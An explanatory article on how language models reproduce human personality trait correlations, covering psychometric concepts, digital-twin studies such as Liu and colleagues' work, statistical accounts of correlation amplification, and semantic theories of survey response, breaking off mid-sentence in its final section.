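# Personality trait structure in language models: what they recover from a few answers and what they represent inside

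## What trait structure is and how it is looked for in a language model

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves, such as being extraverted or prone to worry. Traits are correlated. For example, people who worry a lot also tend to report more stress and less resilience. Trait structure is the pattern of these correlations across many traits and people.

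A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text describes people, so it also carries information about which traits go together. Researchers look for this trait structure in models' answers to personality questionnaires and in the numbers models compute while producing an answer. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, for example, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models a few questionnaire answers from each of 816 people and compared the pattern in the models' predictions with the pattern in the people's own answers.

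### From answers to trait scores

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality in terms of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five is based on the lexical hypothesis, which *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes as the idea that everyday language already encodes the fundamental characteristics of personality, often as single words. In 1936, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed about 18,000 such terms. Over the next half century, researchers used statistical methods to reduce the list to five broad dimensions, according to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026). Replications across languages also support a six-trait model called HEXACO.

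Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they ask about it with short statements called items. The examples below come from a 50-item questionnaire in the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection.

| Trait | Item that points to the high end | Item that points to the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Have a vivid imagination. | Am not interested in abstract ideas. |
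| Conscientiousness | Get chores done right away. | Shirk my duties. |
| Extraversion | Start conversations. | Keep in the background. |
| Agreeableness | Sympathize with others' feelings. | Insult people. |
| Neuroticism | Get stressed out easily. | Seldom feel blue. |

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The statements for one trait form a scale, and many longer scales divide into subscales with their own scores. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a scale score is the sum of the ratings, after each rating of a reverse-worded statement is subtracted from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. Someone who rates "Start conversations" 4 and "Keep in the background" 2 therefore gets 4 points of extraversion from each.

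Reverse-worded items guard against careless agreement. The extraversion scale has five items worded in each direction, so a respondent who marks 5 on all ten gets 25 points from one half and, after reverse scoring, 5 from the other. The total is 30, the midpoint of the scale, so the respondent looks average rather than extraverted, and anyone who inspects the answers can see that they contradict each other. The questionnaire also mixes the items of different scales together to encourage people to read each statement for its content.

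### The network of relations

A test score means little until we can relate it to the rest of a person's life. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a psychologist can know that a test measures something like anxiety when no perfect measure of it exists. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to what people can observe. They called this interlocking system of laws a nomological network.

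Their illustration uses an imaginary test and several correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together; 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose that scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. An ambition test should have correlated with those last two, so the near-zero correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the strong ones do.

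In practice researchers summarise part of such a network in a correlation matrix, a table with the same traits along both sides. An invented one for three traits might look like this:

| | Neuroticism | Stress | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Stress | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Resilience | −0.30 | −0.20 | 1.00 |

The diagonal contains only 1s, because every trait correlates perfectly with itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half. That leaves three informative numbers. A matrix of 16 subscales has 120 of them, and one of 385 traits has 73,920.

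Some papers call this pattern of relations a "nomothetic network" or "nomothetic span." Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, take "nomothetic span" from the psychologist Susan Embretson, who distinguished it from the processes by which a respondent arrives at an answer. The distinction matters for language models because a model could reproduce the relations through processes quite unlike the human ones.

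### Comparing a model's pattern with the human one

To get a correlation matrix from a model, a researcher gives it facts about one real person, often that person's answers to one questionnaire, and asks it to answer a different questionnaire as that person would. A model set up this way is sometimes called a digital twin. The researcher repeats this for several hundred people, then correlates the simulated answers in the same way as human answers.

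Liu and colleagues compare the correlations between traits in the simulated scores with those in real people's scores, which shows whether the model reproduces which relations are strong and which are weak. They argue against relying here on a comparison of each simulated score with the person's real score. If neuroticism is only weakly related to another trait in real people, nobody could predict that trait well from neuroticism, however well they understood psychology.

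Two figures summarise the comparison. Structural alignment is the correlation between the entries of the model's matrix and the matching entries of the human one (some papers give its square, R²). The amplification slope is the slope of the straight line, fitted by regression, that predicts the model's entries from the human entries. Suppose a model produces 0.60, −0.45 and −0.30 where the invented people above produced 0.40, −0.30 and −0.20. Every relation is 1.5 times as strong in the model as in the people, so alignment is a perfect 1 and the slope is 1.5. A slope below 1 would mean that the model makes the relations weaker than they are in people.

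The signs of the correlations alone can produce much of a high alignment. For example, a model that gives 0.40, −0.20 and −0.30 has the two negative correlations in the wrong order, but its alignment is still 0.97. Scoring resilience in the opposite direction, as fragility, makes all the correlations positive and lowers the alignment to 0.50, even though the people and the model are the same.

### Random error and what it does to correlations

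Part of a slope above 1 can come from random error in people's answers rather than from exaggeration by the model. A respondent may misread an item, lose concentration or have a bad morning. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true value plus measurement error, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner explain in *The reliability paradox* (2017). Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. A reliable measure ranks people in much the same order each time.

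Random error weakens the correlations that researchers observe, an effect known as attenuation. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two traits truly correlate at 0.53 and both scales have a reliability of 0.75, the square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.75, and the observed correlation is about 0.40 (0.53 × 0.75).

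Correction for attenuation reverses this calculation. It estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Applied to the invented matrix, with reliabilities of 0.75 throughout, it turns 0.40, −0.30 and −0.20 into roughly 0.53, −0.40 and −0.27. A model that reproduced these true relations without noise would show a slope of 1.33 against the raw human data, even though it exaggerated nothing. The model with a slope of 1.5 would still have a slope of about 1.13 after the correction, and only the excess over 1 needs another explanation.

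The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of reliability. Most studies use Cronbach's alpha, which they calculate from how strongly a scale's items correlate on a single occasion. Ellis points out that alpha is generally a lower bound on reliability, so a correction based on it can overcorrect. Alpha also rises as a scale gets longer. In his example, a test that mixes two unrelated qualities has an alpha of 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with twenty items of the same kinds. The corrected correlation also becomes unstable when reliabilities are low. The simulations in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* include corrected correlations above 1, the maximum for a real correlation.

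### Factors, and whether a test works the same way in two groups

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's answer to an item is the sum of their levels on each factor, each multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder that the factors don't explain. "Feel comfortable around people" should have a high loading on extraversion and loadings near zero on the other four traits, while "Keep in the background" should have a strong negative loading on extraversion. Psychologists call this pattern simple structure, and they design Big Five questionnaires to produce it in human samples. Cronbach and Meehl held that anyone who regards the factors as real dimensions of personality has a substantial burden of proof. A more modest view is that the factors are a convenient frame of reference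 for describing behaviour.

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two groups. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) write this as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the answers, w is the trait level and v is the group. Once the trait level is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the answers. For example, two equally extraverted people, one from Boston and one from San Francisco, should be equally likely to agree that they start conversations. If they aren't, a difference between the cities' average scores might reflect the questionnaire rather than the people. Researchers usually check for invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires that the same items group together in both samples, and metric invariance also requires that the loadings match. Psychologists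 run these checks before they take a test from one human population to another, but researchers disagree about whether human personality tests pass them for language models.

### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations whose settings training has adjusted. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in turn, with each layer updating every token's list using the tokens that came before it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, a researcher can read off the probability of each rating.

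The list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that several of these studies use, it contains 3,584 numbers. "Instruct" means that the model is instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, while a base model has had only the original training to continue text. An activation defines a point in space, just as two numbers define a point on a map. No single number in it obviously stands for extraversion, but researchers can test whether the points for extraverted text lie to one side of the points for introverted text.

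Geng and colleagues have the model write replies as characters at the high pole of a trait, then as characters at the low pole. They average the activations for each set of replies and subtract the low-pole average from the high-pole average to get the trait direction. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the high pole and (1, 2) for the low pole, the direction would be (3 − 1, 1 − 2), or (2, −1).

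Once researchers have a direction for each trait, they can compare each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways. The table of these similarities is called the trait geometry, and it has the same layout as a human correlation matrix. If the two tables resemble each other, the directions for neuroticism and stress should be close together, and the direction for resilience should point away from both.

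Researchers usually measure that resemblance with the Mantel correlation. Like structural alignment, it correlates the entries above the diagonal in one matrix with the matching entries in the other, but its significance is tested differently. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, and the entries of a matrix are not independent, since one badly measured trait affects every entry in its row. Researchers therefore shuffle the traits in one matrix, moving rows and columns together so that the matrix keeps its structure but its traits no longer line up with those in the other. They then recompute the correlation, and typically repeat this 10,000 times. If the correspondence is real, the original correlation should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. With three traits the test would be useless, because only six orders exist and the correct one would come up by chance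 one time in six.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity, such as a person's stress score, from the activations alone. The researcher fits the formula on some of the people and must then test it on the rest, because with thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred people, a formula can fit almost anything by accident. For the same reason, many studies use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

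Steering changes the model's computation rather than only observing it. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of a trait direction to its activations and lets the remaining layers run. In the two-number example, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (4, 1). If the output then changes in the expected way, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

### Three questions and three grades of evidence

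These methods address three questions that are easy to confuse. Two of them are whether a model can simulate the trait pattern of people and whether it represents that pattern internally. To test simulation, researchers have the model play many individuals and check whether the correlations among its answers resemble the human ones. Evidence of internal representation has to come from activations, because a program might produce human-looking correlations from associations between the wordings of questions, without representing any trait.

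A third question is whether a model has a personality of its own that a questionnaire can measure. Success on the other two questions does not answer it, just as an actor who can play both anxious and calm characters understands anxiety but is not necessarily anxious. To study this question, researchers give the model no person to imitate and treat its answers as self-report. Trait structure exists only across many respondents, which raises a problem that human testing does not have. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether a model is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a member.

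Internal evidence also varies in strength, and *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the levels. The weakest finding is that a probe can decode information about a trait from the model's activations. This shows that the activations contain enough to predict a score, but part of the inference may happen in the probe rather than the model. If the prompt includes a person's neuroticism answers, the activations will carry some trace of them, and a probe trained on real stress scores can learn the link between neuroticism and stress by itself.

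The evidence is stronger if the model's trait directions are arranged like the human pattern of trait correlations. Researchers extract each direction separately and supply no information about how the traits relate, so a match cannot come from a probe that has learned the human correlations. But as Geng and colleagues point out, a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it.

The strongest of the three is that changing a direction selectively changes the model's answers. Pushing a model towards neuroticism should make it agree more with items about stress and less with items about resilience. If it agrees more with every item, the direction has little to do with neuroticism in particular. Even a selective effect shows only that the direction can influence answers. Hsu and colleagues distinguish this from showing that the model relies on the direction when it infers a person's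 answers on one questionnaire from their answers on another.

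## Predicting nine questionnaires from twenty Big Five answers

Whether a model can simulate people's trait pattern is the easiest of the three questions to test, because the test needs only the model's answers. For each of 816 people in China, Liu and colleagues gave models the person's answers to 20 Big Five items and no other information about them. The models then had to predict that person's answer to every item of nine other questionnaires.

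### The task and the baselines

The participants had completed all ten questionnaires, so every prediction could be compared with a real answer. They had answered online during the COVID-19 pandemic, as part of a larger study of risk perception. The Big Five questionnaire was a short IPIP form with four items per trait. The prompt contained instructions to play a specific person and listed the 20 statements with that person's answers in words, such as "You get chores done right away: Neutral". The model then gave a number for each new statement.

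The nine target questionnaires cover perceived stress, coping style, trait anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and behaviour, and future time perspective (how people see the time ahead of them). Several have subscales, such as tenacity, strength and optimism for resilience, so the nine questionnaires give 21 scores in total.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. They ran five of these in both an ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 12 configurations. The task was zero-shot, meaning the models had no examples of how other participants had answered.

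The researchers also ran simpler methods on the same task. A nearest-neighbour method finds the participants whose Big Five answers are most similar to a given person's and averages their scores. Linear regression predicts each score as a weighted sum of the 20 answers, with weights fitted to the human data. A support vector machine is also fitted to the human data but can capture more complicated relationships.

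The last baseline uses only the wording of the questions. A program built for search engines rates how relevant each Big Five statement is to each target statement, and these ratings become the weights in a weighted sum of the person's answers. If "Get stressed out easily" is highly relevant to an item about feeling overwhelmed, a person's answer to the first counts heavily in predicting the second. The researchers flipped the direction of the predictions for reverse-worded items.

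### How well the patterns matched

The main comparison uses the correlations between the five Big Five traits and the 21 target scores, 105 in the human data and 105 in the model data. Liu and colleagues report an R² above 0.88 between the two sets across the models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, R² was 0.92 and the slope was 1.42, so where people show a correlation of 0.40, the model's predictions typically show one near 0.57. All 12 configurations had slopes above 1. The researchers call this exaggeration "structural amplification."

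A second comparison leaves out the Big Five and uses only the correlations among the target scores. This is a harder test because the prompt contains neither score in any pair. Gemini's result hardly changed, with an R² of 0.91 and a slope of 1.41.

The match is too close to be luck, because the real R² lay far outside the range Liu and colleagues got when they shuffled the model's correlations 1,000 times. Shuffling whole traits, as the Mantel test does, would have been stricter. The signs of the correlations could also account for some of the fit.

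The format of the prompt made almost no difference to Gemini's slope. The slope was 1.41 when the 20 Big Five items came in random order, and again 1.42 when the model predicted each target item in a separate prompt. The second check is more informative because a model that answers a whole questionnaire in one reply might make its answers consistent with each other, which alone would strengthen the correlations. Separate prompts rule this out, but not effects of the input, because every prompt still contained the same 20 answers.

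The wording baseline did much worse, with an R² of 0.52 and a slope of 0.99. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match similar words, and report that the models approached the accuracy of methods trained on the human data. This is impressive because a regression has to learn from hundreds of people that neuroticism goes with intolerance of uncertainty. The language models had no such data, so they must already have contained that knowledge.

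### Predictions for individual people

A close match between patterns doesn't mean that a model can tell what a particular person is like. The appendix gives the correlation between predicted and real scores, averaged over the target scores, for five of the models:

| Model | Mean correlation with people's real scores | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.374 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.376 | 1.38 |
| GLM | 0.418 | 1.52 |
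| Qwen | 0.432 | 1.56 |
| Claude | 0.442 | 1.62 |

A correlation of 0.442 corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between people (0.442² ≈ 0.20), and one of 0.374 to about a seventh. The predictions therefore miss most of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. This is partly a limit of the task, since a usually calm person's stress from looking after a sick parent can't be inferred from twenty answers about general personality.

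The pattern of correlations can still be accurate, because each correlation is calculated across all 816 people. If the model correctly predicts that worriers report more stress on average, the relation appears in the simulated data even though many individual predictions are wrong. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a similar result from four preregistered studies with nationally representative samples. Simulated questionnaire data reliably reproduced the factor structure of real answers but did not reliably measure individuals.

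Models with larger slopes also made better individual predictions, and the relation across models was close to linear (R² = 0.95). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that amplification is not an incidental artefact.

### The noise-filtering account

Liu and colleagues propose that a model exaggerates the relations between traits because it behaves like an idealised participant. People's answers contain random error and reflect differences in how they use a rating scale, whereas a model answers every questionnaire in one consistent style. On this view, the model's correlations are the ones people would show if their answers contained no noise.

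One piece of evidence is that the model data are more consistent. Cronbach's alpha averages 0.87 in the model data and 0.75 in the human data, and it is higher for the models on 16 of the 18 scales compared. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the slopes fell to around 1.0 for all the models.

In a rough calculation where every scale has a reliability of 0.75, the correction makes each human correlation a third larger, so the slope shrinks to three quarters of its old value. Gemini's slope falls from 1.42 to about 1.07 and Claude's from 1.62 to about 1.22, so this simple version doesn't bring every model to 1. Liu's team used a separate alpha for each scale, which changes the result somewhat.

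The result also depends on whether the model's correlations are corrected for random error. Liu and colleagues corrected only the human correlations, which makes sense if the models' answers contain no such error. But if an alpha of 0.87 means that the model data contain some error too, both sides need correcting. Gemini's slope of 1.41 for the correlations among the target scores then falls only to about 1.22 (1.41 × 0.75 ÷ 0.87). In a different sample, Hsu and colleagues found that slopes stayed above 1 even when they corrected only the human side.

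To find people whose answers contained less noise, the researchers also used response times to pick out 309 attentive participants. They compared the correlations among the Big Five traits in this group with those in the full sample. The slope was 1.08, so the correlations were slightly stronger in the attentive group, as the account predicts. But the difference is small compared with the 42% by which Gemini exaggerates. The attentive participants surely made some errors too, so this comparison gives only a lower limit on the effect of noise.

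In their last test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the predictions of the linear regression. As they increased the noise, the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They describe this as near-causal evidence that language models amplify correlations by filtering noise. The experiment shows that noise in predictions lowers the slope, but also that an ordinary regression exaggerates the correlations about as much as the language models do.

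### A simpler account: shared inputs

The regression result suggests another explanation, which comes from elementary statistics rather than from Liu's paper. Predicted scores leave out whatever the inputs can't predict about a person, so scores predicted from the same inputs tend to correlate more strongly with each other than the real scores do.

Suppose that neuroticism correlates at 0.6 with stress and at 0.5 with low resilience, and that nothing else connects stress with low resilience. Among real people, stress and low resilience then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If someone predicts both from neuroticism alone, with all scores in standard units, the best prediction of stress is 0.6 times a person's neuroticism score, and the best prediction of low resilience is 0.5 times that score. The two predictions correlate at 1.0 because both are positive multiples of the same score.

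| Correlation | Real people | Predictions from neuroticism | Predictions with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and stress | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Neuroticism and low resilience | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stress and low resilience | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column adds a random number to each prediction, separately for stress and for low resilience, with just enough spread to make the scores vary as much as they do in real people. This restores all three correlations.

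Suppose we add extraversion as a second input, and it correlates at −0.3 with low resilience but not at all with stress or neuroticism. The predictions for stress and low resilience now correlate at 0.86 instead of 1.0, while the real correlation is still 0.30. Twenty answers covering five traits let the predictions differ more, so a slope of around 1.5 is more plausible than the huge exaggeration in the first example.

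In the data used to fit a linear regression, the correlation between an input and a predicted score equals the input's correlation with the real score divided by R, where R is the correlation between the predicted and real scores. R is below 1 unless the predictions are perfect, so the correlations with predicted scores are too strong. If R is 0.6, they are 1.67 times as strong as the real ones. The rule doesn't cover correlations between two predicted scores, which could be too weak. For example, if losing a job raised people's stress and lowered their resilience, predictions based on personality would miss that connection.

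Statisticians know this problem from work on missing data. In *Predicting missing values* (2026), van Buuren simulated samples of 1,000 cases, deleted half the values of one variable and filled the gaps with the best available predictions. When the variable was hard to predict, its correlation with one of the predictors rose from 0.48 to 0.60. If every value had been a prediction, as in Liu's experiment, the correlation would be about 0.94 by the rule above. Adding suitable random noise to each prediction brought the correlation back to 0.48 but doubled the average squared error, so the predictions that were most accurate for individual cases distorted the correlation across the sample.

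The two accounts differ on what the predictions leave out. In the example, neuroticism explains 36% of the variation in stress. If the stress scale has a reliability of 0.75, another 25% is random error, and the remaining 39% is real differences in stress unrelated to neuroticism. A perfect noise filter would remove only the random error. If the resilience scale were equally reliable, this would raise the correlation between stress and low resilience from 0.30 to 0.40. Predictions from neuroticism also remove the real differences, which raises the correlation to 1.0.

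### What the baselines imply

The linear regression had a slope of at least 1.55, which is higher than Gemini's, DeepSeek's or GLM's and close to Qwen's. A linear regression is a weighted sum and has no idealised understanding of personality, so a slope above 1 can't be evidence of such understanding in a language model. The fall in the slopes to around 1 after the correction for attenuation isn't evidence of it either, because the regression's slope would also fall, from 1.55 to about 1.16 with a reliability of 0.75.

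The nearest-neighbour baseline had a lower slope than any of the language models, and shared inputs can explain this too. If the method copied the scores of the single most similar participant, those scores would include all the individual variation that the Big Five can't predict, so the correlations among them would be about as strong as in real people. Averaging over several neighbours removes some of this variation and strengthens the correlations, but usually less than a regression fitted to the whole sample does.

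The wording baseline, also a noise-free calculation from the same 20 answers, exaggerates the human correlations nearly as much as Gemini does. Liu and colleagues interpreted its slope of only 0.99 as a failure to amplify, but a slope equals the correlation between the two sets of correlations multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The baseline's R² of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of 0.72, so a slope of 0.99 means that its correlations are spread about 1.37 times as widely as the human ones. For Gemini the ratio is about 1.48. The baseline often exaggerates the wrong relations, which lowers its slope.

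Differences in random variation can explain even the near-perfect link between slope and individual accuracy. Suppose all the models make roughly the same predictions, but some add more random variation than others. This variation weakens the predicted scores' correlations with people's real scores and with the Big Five answers by the same factor, so the slope and the accuracy should rise and fall in proportion. They do in the table of five models, where the slope divided by the mean correlation is between 3.6 and 3.8 for every model. The link shows that the more accurate models add less random variation or use better weights, but it isn't independent evidence that amplification is a form of insight.

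Political surveys can distinguish the two accounts. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models answer three US surveys as people described by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The political party in the prompt explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as party does among real people. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the models, exaggerated the most, so better models don't seem to solve the problem.

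Bang and colleagues found that adding randomness to the simulated people lowers the correlations but also makes the simulated people unstable, which suggests that they lacked more than random error. With one model, Qwen, the usual ways of adding variety left the agreement between two answers to the same question at 33% to 59% of the level that real people reached over ten days. Giving each simulated person lasting views that departed from the party line on particular issues worked better. At the same level of stability, this method reproduced the human correlations more closely than any alternative in all six combinations of model and survey. So the simulated people had mostly lacked stable differences of opinion, as the shared-input account predicts. These surveys measured political opinions rather than traits, and nobody has yet run the same test on Liu's questionnaires.

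Human measurement error surely contributes something to the slopes, but the evidence gives little reason to think the models filter it out in any special way. Shared inputs explain why the models' slopes are above 1, why the regression's slope is too, and why noise reduces it. They don't explain how the models find the right pattern, which requires roughly the right weights. The high R² is the evidence that the models have those weights.

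### The reasoning the models wrote down

Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning traces, the text that models write in thinking mode before they answer, to find out where the predictions come from. They had other language models read each trace and list the Big Five items that the prediction relied on. This gave a profile of how much weight each of the 20 items received. The profiles of different models were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.934.

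The researchers then compared these profiles with the weights in a regression trained on the human data. When they added up the weights for each trait, the average correlation was 0.981. The models' reasoning therefore drew on neuroticism, for example, about as much as the regression did. For single items the correlation was lower, at 0.621 in the November 2025 preprint and 0.207 in the later version. Liu's team concludes that the models work from broad concepts and don't distinguish well between the items within a trait.

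The correlation by trait compares only five numbers at a time, so a model that relies heavily on the one or two most important traits will already score high. The low correlation by item may come partly from the method. If a trace mentions only that a person is "prone to worry", the model that reads it cannot reliably tell which of the four neuroticism items to credit. The regression weights are also uncertain, because items for the same trait are correlated and a regression can divide the weight among them in many ways with almost the same result.

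The traces often contain a short description of the person, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". From this, Liu and colleagues propose that the models first compress the 20 answers into a summary in words, then work out the new answers from that summary. To test this, the researchers ran the task again with only the summary in the prompt, and once more with both the summary and the 20 answers. The table gives the mean correlation with people's real scores in each condition.

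| Model | Summary only | 20 answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.389 |
| DeepSeek | 0.361 | 0.376 | 0.402 |
| GLM | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.421 |
| Qwen | 0.399 | 0.432 | 0.435 |
| Claude | 0.403 | 0.442 | 0.445 |

The models kept between 91% and 96% of their accuracy when given only the summary. Liu and colleagues compare the summaries to sufficient statistics, which keep all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. The summaries fall just short of that standard, since every model did slightly worse without the original answers.

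Every model did best when given both the answers and the summary. The researchers suggest that the summaries contain "emergent, second-order information" about how a person's traits combine, but for GLM, Qwen and Claude the gain was only 0.003. A summary can't contain anything new about a person, because the model wrote it from the same 20 answers. It can only add the model's general knowledge about people or save some of the work of interpreting the answers. Either would be useful even if no information emerged from the combination of traits.

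The summaries also came from traces in which the model was already predicting a particular questionnaire, and some include the model's conclusions. The example above also mentions the person's risk perception and a habit of overestimating the probability of negative events, so a prompt about risk that includes it already contains part of the prediction. A fairer test would use summaries written before the model had seen any of the target questions.

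### Whether the written reasoning produced the answers

Even a sensible trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the faithfulness of such traces, meaning whether the written steps cause the answer or only justify it afterwards. A model could answer 6 on an anxiety item because of associations that never appear in the text, and still write a plausible paragraph about neuroticism.

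The summary experiment partly answers this worry by showing that the model makes similar predictions when the prompt contains only a summary. It doesn't show that the model relied on the summary when it also had the 20 answers. To test that, researchers could change the summary partway through a trace, for instance by describing an anxious person as calm, while keeping the 20 answers the same. If the predictions shifted to match the altered summary, that would suggest the model uses its written reasoning, whereas predictions that still matched the answers would suggest the summary has little effect.

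All 12 configurations amplified the correlations, including those that write no reasoning before they answer, so written summaries can't be necessary for the effect. The models might form something like a summary internally, but testing that would require examining their activations, and Liu's experiment examined only text.

Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the models possess "genuine psychological reasoning capabilities rather than mere semantic pattern matching". Their results show that the models have learned a good deal about which traits go together and can apply it to hundreds of people, given only 20 answers from each. Whether this amounts to reasoning depends on how the models do it. A model might infer from a person's answers that they are anxious, then predict how an anxious person would answer other questions. Or it might have learned from its training text that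 people who agree with one kind of statement tend to agree with another, and combine 20 such associations without any step that corresponds to anxiety. Either method would produce the right pattern, but would exaggerate it because every score is predicted from the same 20 answers.

The paper's main argument against the second possibility is that the wording baseline did poorly. But that baseline is weak, because it uses a search tool not trained to predict how people answer questionnaires. Language models trained to predict the correlations between items from their wording are a much stronger baseline.

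## How much of trait structure can be read from the wording of questions

If two statements mean nearly the same thing, most people who agree with one will agree with the other. A program that captures only the meanings of words could predict how answers to the two correlate without any information about people. Psychologists argued over a similar explanation of human ratings long before language models existed.

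### The systematic distortion hypothesis

Around 1980, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that much of trait structure exists only in raters' minds. They compared three tables showing how the same kinds of behaviour, such as advising and criticising, relate to each other. The tables came from counts observers made while watching people, the same observers' later ratings from memory, and judgments of how similar the words for the behaviours are in meaning.

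Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise seven such studies. On average, the pattern of meanings correlated at 0.75 with the pattern in the memory ratings, but at only 0.26 with the pattern in the counts. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers can't remember everything they saw and fill the gaps with what the words suggest. For example, someone who remembers a man as talkative might also rate him as friendly because the two words seem to belong together. Under this systematic distortion hypothesis, people may differ in stable ways, but those differences aren't organised into the traits that the ratings suggest.

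Romer and Revelle replied that the counts were the problem. Observers usually ticked only the category that best described each behaviour, so a remark that was both dominant and extraverted counted as 1 for dominance and 0 for extraversion. This makes it hard for categories with overlapping meanings to correlate. If observers use eight categories and tick each once, every pair correlates at −0.14, whatever the categories mean.

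To test this, the researchers gave eight psychology graduate students 32 descriptions of fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." Four students chose the one trait that best fitted each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. All the students then rated the men from memory. The table shows how closely the resulting patterns matched.

| Patterns compared | One trait chosen | All eight traits rated |
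|---|---|---|
| Meanings and immediate judgments | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Meanings and memory ratings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate judgments and memory ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The apparent distortion appeared when students chose a single trait and disappeared when they rated all eight. The experiment was tiny, and the researchers had made each man consistent and described him in trait words, so it can't show how real behaviour is organised. But it shows that the older method could produce signs of distortion even where memory had added very little. Semin and Greenslade objected on other grounds in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, arguing that the hypothesis overlooks the difference between verbs for particular behaviours and adjectives for traits, and that similarity of meaning doesn't affect ratings made with the verbs.

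Romer and Revelle also pointed out that a match between meanings and correlations can be a sign that people are using words correctly. People who use "talkative" and "quiet" correctly will rarely apply both to the same person, so their ratings should follow the meanings of the words even if their memories are perfect.

### The semantic theory of survey response

Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, applied a similar idea to questionnaires. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same. Likewise, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job." According to their semantic theory of survey response, survey items are related largely because their meanings overlap. We might then learn little about workplaces from a correlation between job satisfaction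 and loyalty that we couldn't have worked out from the questions.

The researchers measured the overlaps with older language-processing methods. One of these, latent semantic analysis, represents words by the texts they occur in. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although they share no words. In surveys of leadership, motivation and work outcomes, such measures explained 60–86% of the variation in the response patterns. Some of that came from knowing which scale each item belonged to. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, estimate that similarity alone explained 47–79% across three samples. These figures also come from formulas fitted to the same item pairs they explain, which tends to inflate them.

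The theory failed on a Big Five questionnaire, where the items' meanings predicted almost nothing. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because some personality tests deliberately use items that are not near-synonyms. Newer methods have recovered structure from the wording of such tests, so the crude tools of 2014 probably caused part of the failure.

### From two statements to a predicted correlation

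The newer methods use sentence-embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, started from a general-purpose model of this kind. It turns two items into a predicted correlation as follows:

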